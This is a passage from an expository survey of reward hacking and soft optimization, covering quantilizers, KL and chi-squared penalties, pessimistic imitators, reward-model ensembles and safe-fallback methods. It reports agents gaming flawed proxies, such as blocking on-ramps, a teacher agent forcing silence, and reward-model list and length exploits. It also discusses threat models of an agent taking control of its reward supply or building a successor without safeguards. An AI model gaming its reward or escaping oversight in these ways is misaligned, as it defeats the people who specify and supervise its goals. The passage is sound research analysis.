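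This helps with the earlier problem of two drugs that are dangerous only in combination. If the state records both prescriptions, the limit applies directly to how often patients get that combination. But the method assumes the agent knows what its actions will lead to. The colonial governor, who didn't foresee that people would breed cobras, would have calculated the wrong visit ratios.

### Measuring the correlation

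Laidlaw and colleagues derive the strength of a penalty from the correlation *r* between the proxy and the true reward under the baseline. Their agent maximizes

average proxy reward − σ√(1 − *r*²) × √(chi-squared divergence),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the baseline. With the earlier correlation of about 0.37 for the 1,000 plans, the weight is about 93 percent of σ.

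They tested this in five simulated tasks, each with a plausible but flawed proxy. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and an unrestrained agent learned to block highway on-ramps with its cars to keep highway traffic moving freely. The pandemic task's proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and the glucose task's proxy gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. The chatbot task used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In the last task, a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered.

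The table gives the median true reward over five runs. The last column shows agents that trained on the true reward itself.

| Task | Baseline | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | True reward known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
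| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

(In the chatbot task, penalizing actions is the same as penalizing states and actions.)

Without a penalty, the agents always did far worse than the baseline. The chi-squared penalty improved on the baseline in every task, while the usual KL penalty barely improved on it in the pandemic and glucose tasks. This is good evidence that softening can work in fairly complicated settings, but weaker evidence that designers can find the right amount of softening. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of weights and reported the one that gave the highest true reward, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't do.

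*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng, makes the same criticism. Its method, which prepares for the worst case, also gives a guarantee for the 1,000 plans. If an agent picks each plan with a probability proportional to its proxy reward, the paper's formula gives an average true value of about 6.27 for every true reward that has the same average, spread and correlation with the proxy under the baseline. This guarantee is lower than the quantilizer's 8.005, but it also holds when hidden effects can be beneficial.

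Liu and colleagues trained agents with nine settings of *r* from 0.1 to 0.9, and the right setting varied a lot between tasks. In the tomato task, settings from 0.2 to 0.6 beat the baseline and the rest did far worse. In the traffic task, only 0.3 and 0.4 beat it, and in the pandemic and glucose tasks, only settings of 0.7 and above did. No setting beat the baseline in all four tasks. They suggest starting with a moderate value when nobody knows *r*, but their moderate values of 0.3 and 0.4 did worse than the baseline in the pandemic and glucose tasks.

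Another of their results is directly relevant to unawareness. In one version of the method, the adversary can only change the weights on a known list of features, such as commute time and acceleration. This keeps the agent from guarding against absurd reward functions, and it gave the best results when the list was right. When the true reward depended on features the designer had left off the list, which the adversary could not vary, this version lost much of its advantage, while the version without a list still performed well.

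Like *k*, the correlation doesn't cover situations that the baseline never reaches, so the agent has to recognize and avoid them. In these experiments, a neural network estimated how unusual each situation was. It flagged no such situations in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but Liu and colleagues think it may have missed them.

### Letting caution follow the evidence

Economists face a similar problem when they study people who distrust their own models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, describe a decision maker who has a set of models but fears that none is right. This person also considers possibilities outside the set, gives them less weight the further they are from the nearest model, and judges each action by its worst case. A single number represents how much the person trusts the models. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*,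 Giacomo Lanzani lets that number depend on experience, so concern fades while the models explain the evidence well and grows when they don't. Caution then depends on evidence, but someone still has to decide how quickly unexplained evidence should increase it. This method would also give no warning about plan 1,000 if everything before it went as the models predicted.

### What the designer still has to choose

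These replies mostly move the arbitrariness to *k*, the adversary's budget or the correlation. That is still progress when people can measure the new quantity. The average harm of ordinary behavior and the correlation between a proxy and the true reward are facts about the world, but the weight of a KL penalty is not, so it remains arbitrary until somebody works out which harms it covers.

A universal prior depends on a reference machine, and no experiment can show that one machine is the right one. Soft optimization has an advantage here because evidence can help the designer choose *k* or *r*. The advantage shrinks when harm is rare, because that evidence may then be misleading. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating *r* from a sample of cases where someone knows the true reward, and allowing for the margin of error. But if the sample missed plan 1,000, that margin would be zero. The designer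 would then have to judge what the sample left out, much like someone choosing a prior.

A designer may not need an exact figure, though. Liu and colleagues also propose choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best guarantee available to someone who knew *r*. We can do the same for *k*. Suppose a designer knows only that *k* is between 0.02 and 2. Picking at random from the top 348 plans gives a guarantee within 1.17 of the best possible one for any *k* in that range. If *k* is 2, plain imitation would be slightly better.

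A designer can't use such a calculation to choose the baseline, because changing the baseline changes both *k* and the meaning of *q*. Preparing for the worst case is also a choice, and a designer who trusted particular beliefs about the harm could do better by maximizing. But a designer who has a baseline and can't estimate *k* can at least set *q* to 1 and imitate the baseline, while someone who can't decide on a reference machine has no comparably safe default.

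## What happens when a soft optimizer is anchored to a broad Bayesian model?

Imitating the baseline is a safe default only if the agent has the real baseline. In practice it gets a model trained to predict what people do. A designer who worries about unawareness will want this predictor to have a broad hypothesis space, which combines the two remedies. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that this breadth can undo the benefit of optimizing less hard. Such a predictor can't rule out actions that people would never take, and an optimizer can seek those actions out.

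Suppose people never choose plan 1,000 and choose the other 999 plans equally often. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 and this baseline gets an average true value of about 9.5 and does no hidden harm. If its baseline is instead a predictor that is nearly right but gives plan 1,000 a probability of 1/64, the quantilizer picks that plan about 16 percent of the time, and its average true value falls to about −21.6. The bound of *k*/*q* still holds, but a designer who estimated *k* from people's actual choices would have put it at zero, while the average harm under the predictor is 200/64, or about 3.1.

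### Close to the imitator, far from people

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Training an imitator keeps KL(people‖imitator) small, and a KL budget keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small. The designer wants KL(agent‖people) to be small, but Cohen and colleagues point out that it can be infinite even when the other two are tiny.

In the example, KL(people‖imitator) is ln(64/63), or about 0.016 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes does something they never do. An agent that always picks plan 1,000 has a divergence of only ln 64, or about 4.2 nats, from the imitator.

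With enough data from the same situation, the imitator would learn that people avoid plan 1,000. The main theorem is about new situations, which are harder.

### After something new happens

The imitator in the theorem uses Solomonoff induction, with its universal prior over computable hypotheses, to predict people's next actions from a record of their past ones. An *event* is a condition on the history so far, and it is simple if a short program can check it. Cohen and colleagues prove that when a simple event happens for the first time, some policy can reach any target short of the maximum expected proxy reward while staying within a small KL divergence of the imitator from then on. The proof builds this policy's support inside the imitator itself:

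1. Take any hypothesis about how people act. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and from then on predicts the actions of a near-maximizer.
2. The variant needs some extra code, to check for the event, compute the proxy reward, store a target and search for a policy that reaches it. If this takes Δ bits, the variant's prior is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
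3. Until the event happens, the original and the variant predict the same things, so no data can change the ratio between them.
4. Every hypothesis has such a variant. When the event happens, the variants therefore hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total probability.
5. So the imitator gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-maximizer gives it, and the KL divergence between them is at most Δ ln 2 nats. (The published theorem has a looser limit, Δ/ln 2.)

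This resembles the baseline of random computer programs in the previous section, where a short program for "search for the best plan" took over the quantilizer. Here the designer didn't choose such an unusual baseline, but the imitator still included the short program because it had to consider every hypothesis.

The budget applies to the agent's whole life, so it can be large even when the allowance per token (a word or part of one) is small. An agent allowed an average of 0.01 nats per token has 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens, enough for about 1,440 bits of extra code. A total of 20 nats would cover only 29 bits, which is very little for a search routine. The agent can imitate people without using any of its budget until a suitable event occurs, and then use all of it. One part of the extra code, the stored target, is hard to assess because it depends on the probability that the imitator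 gave to the whole history. That probability may take many bits to specify unless the history has a simple pattern or the agent settles for a rounder, lower target.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the near-maximizing policy is harmful because a capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of whatever supplies it, but the theorem itself doesn't show this. The theorem also doesn't imply that plain imitation is dangerous. If Δ is 29, someone sampling from the imitator would follow one of these variants about once in 540 million tries, and the danger comes from an optimizer that raises those odds. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitators alone would probably not cause human extinction.

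### Why more data helps so slowly

The limit in the theorem doesn't depend on how much human behavior the imitator has seen. More data helps only because more of the simple events will already have occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes more code to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data.

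The proof uses clock readings, such as "It is now step *T*", as events that can happen only once. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. After a million steps, for example, step ten million is still to come and takes hardly more code to specify than step one million. This is less of a worry if the next simple number lies far beyond the agent's lifetime. But other kinds of new events also occur. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets.

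Switching to another measure of distance can make things worse. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If an agent may be up to 0.05 from the baseline on this measure, it can pick plan 1,000 five percent of the time, for an average harm of 10, even when the baseline is a perfect copy of people who never pick it. A finite KL budget at least prevents the agent from picking any plan to which the baseline gives zero probability.

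### A teacher who says nothing

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an older open language model. Their agent played a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the baseline for the teacher's. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

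At first they tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a setting that worked. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty kept it from learning anything. They then built a limit into the agent, as a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned to get much less reward than the others.

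The agents learned to be silent, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and empty lines leave room for many more replies. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget on the first few empty lines. After that, staying silent used almost none of it, since Mixtral itself continued the pattern. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agents did not have enough budget to force silence every time, but they used nearly all of it to make silence more likely.

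GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named teacher won.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against plain Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against plain Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, empty lines stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Someone who tracked only the average divergence per token would have expected the longer conversation to look more normal. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track the total divergence.

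A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the baseline does in one of about 22,000 (e^10) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations people collect for training has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They didn't count such conversations, but their guess is plausible. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from people's than from Mixtral's.

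The experiment supports three parts of the theory: an imitator leaves some probability for behavior people wouldn't show, an optimizer can exploit it, and simple behavior requires especially little departure from the imitator. It doesn't test whether near-maximizing policies are simple *because* they maximize, which the theorem requires, because silence is simple whatever the reward. The agents also didn't need to wait for an unprecedented event, and there was only one imitator, so the experiment doesn't show how slowly more data helps. The result was a rude teacher, which is far less serious than a catastrophe.

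Commenters discussing the paper under the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* disagreed about whether imitation is the weak point. One argued that if an agent can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, it can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. Another replied that rewards extend further, since people would reward a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the steps towards it themselves. A third compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier, and suggested penalizing text that looks abnormal at any scale, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. Silence would probably look odd in a summary, but nobody in the discussion had tested this.

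### Taking the lowest probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proposes a remedy that keeps the broad hypothesis space but changes how the imitator handles uncertainty. The imitator ranks its hypotheses about a person by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses assigns to it. These lowest values usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

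Suppose that, after some new event, two hypotheses are plausible: people still choose evenly among the first 999 plans, or they now always choose plan 1,000. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the two, which is how plan 1,000 could get its one chance in 64. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability that either hypothesis gives each plan. That is zero for every plan, so it asks the person to choose. If the person picks plan 412, for example, the second hypothesis is refuted and the imitator can act alone again.

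If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the lowest probability any of them assigns to an action can't exceed the true probability. An optimizer that stays within a KL budget of this imitator therefore also stays within that budget of the real person. If the person would never do something, neither will the optimizer. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

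The true hypothesis stays plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is its prior probability. If *w* is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires an α of one in 100 million. Designers have to guess *w*, since they don't know which hypothesis is true.

The imitator also asks more often when α is small. The 2022 paper proves that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the imitator eventually asks rarely, though it may never stop. For example, an imitator that asks with probability 1/√*t* at step *t* meets this condition and still asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

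The proven limit on that sum is also enormous. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate their method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator has 531,441 hypotheses about the agent and an α of 10^−14. If the hypotheses start equally likely, the limit is about 2 × 10^50. In 20 simulated runs, the imitator queried the agent an average of about 487 times over roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit. So the method can need far fewer queries than one would expect from its guarantee, at least when the hypotheses are this tidy.

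All of this assumes realizability. Suppose people avoid plan 1,000 for a reason that no hypothesis in the space can express, and every hypothesis assigns the 1,000 plans equal probability. Because the hypotheses agree, the imitator never asks, and it gives plan 1,000 a probability of one in a thousand. A budget of 6.9 nats lets an optimizer pick it every time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that the assumption is unrealistic in many contexts, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly.

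The assumption is still weaker than the one a maximizer needs. The imitator's hypotheses have to include the fact that people avoid plan 1,000, but not the harm it does. That helps with harms that people avoid out of habit or caution without understanding them, but not with the cobra bounty, which a person chose.

Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently for anything like a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate the set of plausible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every possibility that matters. The optimizer may also find no policy within its budget and have to stop and wait for a person. Even if everything worked, they expect only "decently superhuman" performance, since the best plans may be ones no person would try.

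### Doubts about the world

An earlier design applies the same pessimism to the world instead of to people. The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, collects its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. A mentor, who may be a person, takes over when the worst-case expected reward is zero for every policy, or when the agent estimates that the mentor might do much better.

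The safety proof uses almost the same trick as the theorem against KL budgets. For any event, there is a model that matches the true world until the event happens and gives no reward afterward. No evidence can count against this model before the event. If β is high enough, the model stays in the agent's set, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore either does something else or hands over to the mentor. The broad hypothesis space makes the pessimistic agent more cautious, whereas it gave the KL-limited optimizer more freedom.

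Nobody has to describe the harmful event, as long as a program within the allowed speed and memory could recognize it. If the "no reward after this" model starts with a probability of one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to keep the chance that the agent causes the event first below 1 percent. Over time, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. But it treats good and bad novelty alike. In the example with 1,000 plans, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid plan 1,000, but also the other 999 until the mentor had tried them.

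The guarantee again requires the true world to be in the hypothesis space, and no practical algorithm exists for a broad one.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. Its agent maximizes ordinary expected reward under a universal prior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*, so an agent used to good rewards can gain little and lose a great deal by trying something new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below. If *L* is 999 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1, a 0.2 percent chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the takeover, since 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1.

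They prove that if *L* is large enough, the optimizing part of the agent will never be the first to cause a given simple event. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the *L* required. They also prove how fast the agent catches up with its best mentor, which the 2020 paper could not.

This capability result depends on handing control to a mentor at random times, and these handovers become rare only slowly. If future rewards lose 1 percent of their weight per step, the schedule in the theorem leaves mentors in charge about 70 percent of the time around step one million and about 26 percent around step one billion. Ebtekar and Cohen list other limits. The agent is uncomputable, it can't surpass its mentors in ways that a simple program can recognize, and it might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs and that a mentor couldn't stop.

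### Versions a computer can run

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) develops a similar idea. Its method takes several models and assumes that *s* of them are safe, but does not need to identify which. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models give that output, divided by the average over all the models. After *R* failed attempts it gives no answer. For any definition of "unsafe", the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average chance for the *s* safest models.

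Instead of realizability, this method requires that enough of the models are safe and that the safe ones often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Suppose two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 0.2. With 20 attempts, the method fails to answer at most 12 percent of the time, but the guarantee only limits its risk to 20 times that of the safe models. In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned one of those pictures, and with four attempts it always gave an answer. For long texts, it would nearly always fail to answer, because even harmless language models may give the same passage very different probabilities.

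The proxy reward can also be made pessimistic. In the experiments of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the reward model had been trained to be pessimistic, the language model did better without the penalty, and it performed well even though it had moved far from its baseline.

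## What have experiments found when both remedies were tried?

Researchers have tried versions of both remedies on the same tasks, first with simulated robots and later with language models. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that gets an order at every step and can either follow it or act on its estimate of what the person really wants. Blind obedience is the trusted baseline. The robot's hypothesis space is its list of features the person might care about.

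In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot has ten possible actions, and a person's preferences put a weight on each of ten features. The person usually orders a good action but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates the weights from past orders and picks the action that scores best. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is right, an ideal robot of this kind does at least as well on average as an obedient one, because it can correct the person's mistakes.

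Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong list of features. A robot with extra features obeyed more often than it should have, but it still did better than a blindly obedient robot and eventually gained the full advantage over it. A robot with missing features obeyed too rarely and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. They conclude that having too many features is far better than having too few. This is good evidence for enlarging the hypothesis space, provided the extra features include the ones that matter.

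The same study also tested a robot that checks its own model. It follows the first ten orders and checks separately whether each one would be the best choice under any set of weights. If too many orders fail this check, it obeys from then on. This robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The check works best when the robot's model is missing many features. If the robot knows only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so it can't explain an order to take any of the other eight actions. But if it knows nine of the ten features, some set of weights will almost always make any given action best. The robot would then pass the check even if the missing feature were the one that mattered most.

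### Wide beliefs and cautious plans

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the proxy reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. It assumes that a designer picks a proxy with probability proportional to e^(β × V), where V is the true value of the behavior that the proxy produces in the training environment and β measures the designer's skill.

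A designer trains a robot on maps that are 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the robot then has to cross maps where 5 percent of the squares are lava. Since no training map contained lava, any reward weight on lava would have produced the same behavior in training. The proxy reward is therefore no evidence about lava's true weight, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

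Broad uncertainty about rewards doesn't protect the robot if it maximizes expected reward. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, which is higher than the −0.2 that one of the experiment's proxies gave grass, so the robot would choose to cross lava over grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot score each square by the lowest reward in a sample of plausible reward functions. In this example, lava would count as −10.

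The cautious robot avoided lava far better than one that took the proxy literally, even in a harder version where it had no lava feature and perceived each square only as a list of 50 numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target. The cautious robot had a harder inference because the behavior it reasoned from was planned using the classifier's labels rather than the raw numbers.

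Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test cautious planning without the wide beliefs, so we can't tell how much each part contributed. The robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. And its hypothesis space must contain a hypothesis close to the true reward, which they note it probably wouldn't if the robot perceived terrain only as color values.

### Several reward models at once

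Developers can train several reward models instead of one, which gives a language model a small hypothesis space about what people want. The models in such an *ensemble* usually learn from the same data but start from different random settings. Where the models disagree, the score is uncertain.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared reward model ensembles to a KL penalty. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its judgments, and in some tests they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

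With best-of-*n* selection from up to 12,500 answers and the flipped labels, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 75 percent over a single reward model. The two cautious rules showed no Goodhart effect, but the mean did. One member's error can inflate the mean. If four members correctly score an output at 0 and the fifth scores it at 60, the mean is 12, while the lowest score is still 0.

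The reinforcement learning results are more relevant to the choice between remedies. Without a KL penalty, the cautious ensembles reduced the Goodhart effect but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times stronger, and performance fell significantly. So in this experiment, combining an ensemble with a small penalty worked better than using a large penalty alone.

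### Errors that every member shares

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human preferences. It compared ensembles of reward models that shared pretraining (the initial training on general text) with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. In best-of-*n* selection, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3 percent of the time on average. The win rate was 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 percent for one with separate pretraining.

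The members of the ensemble still shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant to be helpful, the proportion of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every member rewarded these patterns, so combining their scores didn't prevent them.

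An ensemble detects an error only when its members disagree. If five reward models all give plan 1,000 its proxy reward of 10, the mean and the lowest score are both 10 and the variance is zero, so all three rules select it. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to be too confident about outputs far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimization pushes the language model towards such outputs.

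The training also included a KL penalty, but a model can change a habit while diverging very little from the starting model. If the starting model used lists 8 percent of the time, raising that to 50 percent would add only about 0.6 nats of divergence. A penalty strong enough to prevent this change would also prevent many improvements.

More diverse ensemble members would help, but pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a common design puts several small scoring networks on top of one pretrained language model. This design needs little compute, but all the members rely on the same representation, which makes shared errors more likely.

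Even when members disagree, the agent's response depends on more than its beliefs. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study a policy with a KL penalty of weight β and a reward whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Deriving the policy from Bayes' rule in one standard way gives an effective reward of

μ + σ²/(2β),

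so the policy favors uncertain outputs. If the agent instead prepares for an adversary who can shift its beliefs at a cost, the effective reward is

μ − σ²/(2β).

With a mean of 2, a variance of 1 and a β of 0.5, the effective reward is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, although the agent has the same beliefs in both. When all the members agree, σ² is zero and the two formulas give the same answer. This result is theoretical, with no experiments, but it fits the lava example, where wide beliefs helped only because the robot planned cautiously.

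### Stopping early and staying familiar

In best-of-*n* selection, *n* directly sets the strength of optimization, which makes it easy to study how much is too much. With the 1,000 plans, the average true value rises from 4.805 at *n* = 1 to about 7.38 at *n* = 6, then falls to about −9.1 at *n* = 100. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that finds the best stopping point.

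They argue that the average true reward has at most one turning point as *n* increases, which would make the search easy. That seems too strong as a general rule. Suppose only two of the 1,000 plans have any true value, plan 700 with a value of 1,000 and plan 1,000 with a value of 10. The average rises from about 1.0 at *n* = 1 to 1.5 at *n* = 3, falls to 0.2 at *n* = 20, and rises again to 6.3 at *n* = 1,000.

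A more serious limit is that the algorithm needs the true rewards of a sample of outputs. With the original plans, a small random sample would probably miss plan 1,000, and the largest possible *n* would then look best.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, test a softer way of selecting answers, which uses a chi-squared penalty to keep the chosen answers close to what the language model would normally produce. On grade-school math problems with the smallest of four reward models, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the language model alone. The softer method raised it by 0.9 percent, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, ordinary selection raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the softer method by 12.4 percent. Compared with ordinary selection, the softer method therefore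 helped most when the reward model was poor and lowered accuracy only slightly when it was good. However, Huang and colleagues used the best penalty strength they found, and many of their other differences weren't statistically significant.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this kind of softening is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers, including good ones. They instead use novelty detection to adjust the reward, training a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, and they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward.

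The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best *n* and then at *n* = 512. The detector was trained only on problems like those in the first row.

| Task | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| Harder math | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| Varied reasoning problems | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

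Combining the two remedies worked best on familiar problems. On the other two tasks, where the reward model was least reliable, the agent did best by ignoring it and picking the most familiar answer. This favors soft optimization, but the designer wouldn't have known to ignore the reward model there without seeing the correct answers.

The detector responds to unfamiliar features of an answer rather than to its mistakes. In one example, the reward model strongly favored a long, wrong answer to a problem about laundry, and the penalty moved it almost to the bottom of 1,000 candidates. Yu and colleagues think this was probably because the answer lacked the usual formatting. A wrong answer in the usual format might have avoided the penalty. Yu and colleagues also found that detectors that reproduced the features more accurately tended to be worse at selecting answers, because they became good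 at reproducing unfamiliar answers too.

Optimizing less hard at one stage of training can also cause problems at a later stage. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a reasoning model closer to its baseline while it learns from a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward) when the model later learns from its own outputs.

### Do developers still use a KL penalty?

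The answer seems to depend on where the reward comes from. When it comes from a learned reward model, a KL penalty is still the standard method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, explains that RLHF typically includes one because the policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. Hahami and colleagues also treat it as standard.

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty when training models on reasoning problems. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two such projects from 2025. In one, Hu and colleagues improved reasoning at large scale using rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. In the other, a team removed the penalty from training on long chains of reasoning, arguing that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better.

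This makes sense if a program can check the answers, because there is no learned reward model to exploit. But the program may still have flaws, and without a penalty, nothing in the objective limits how often the model exploits them. These sources don't establish what the leading companies do when they train their strongest models.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* also objects to the penalty in principle. If the proxy is wrong, an agent with a KL limit still maximizes the wrong thing, only over a smaller set of policies, so correcting the reward would be more direct. This objection is fair when someone knows how to correct the reward, but limiting departure from the baseline is most useful when nobody does.

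Developers can also keep the penalty but change the baseline. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically replacing the baseline with the current model worked better than keeping the original baseline and gradually weakening the penalty. Replacing the baseline gives up part of the protection, because the departures from successive baselines multiply. If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 adopts its own behavior as the new baseline after each round, it picks from the top 100 plans in the first round, from the top ten in the second, and always picks plan 1,000 in the third.

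Updating the reward model at the same time might prevent that. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the Goodhart effect shrank over successive rounds of training as the reward models became more accurate, but the improvement leveled off after about three rounds. The most robust version restarted from the original language model each round, which left less room for optimization. Here again, the best results came from improving the model of what people want while limiting how far the policy could move.

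### Falling back on a safe policy

A robot can optimize fully where it can predict the consequences and return to trusted behavior where it can't. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents such a hybrid, called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy obtained from a simulator or recorded data. An ensemble of neural networks predicts what each action will do, and SOOPER treats disagreement among the networks as uncertainty.

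The designers set a budget for the total cost of unsafe events, such as collisions. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total would reach the budget, it switches to the cautious policy immediately. Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has used 4. It can go ahead if it estimates a future cost of 5, but must switch if greater uncertainty raises the estimate to 7.

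SOOPER does its risky exploration in its own simulation, where it gets extra reward for visiting situations in which its model is uncertain. As it learns from the real system, the model improves and becomes less uncertain, so SOOPER falls back on the cautious policy for protection less often.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from what the cautious policy had trained on. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five, and did at least as well as any competing method that also stayed within it. They then used SOOPER to train a real remote-controlled car to drive around three tires to a goal. Over five runs, the car ended up with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and never exceeded the budget.

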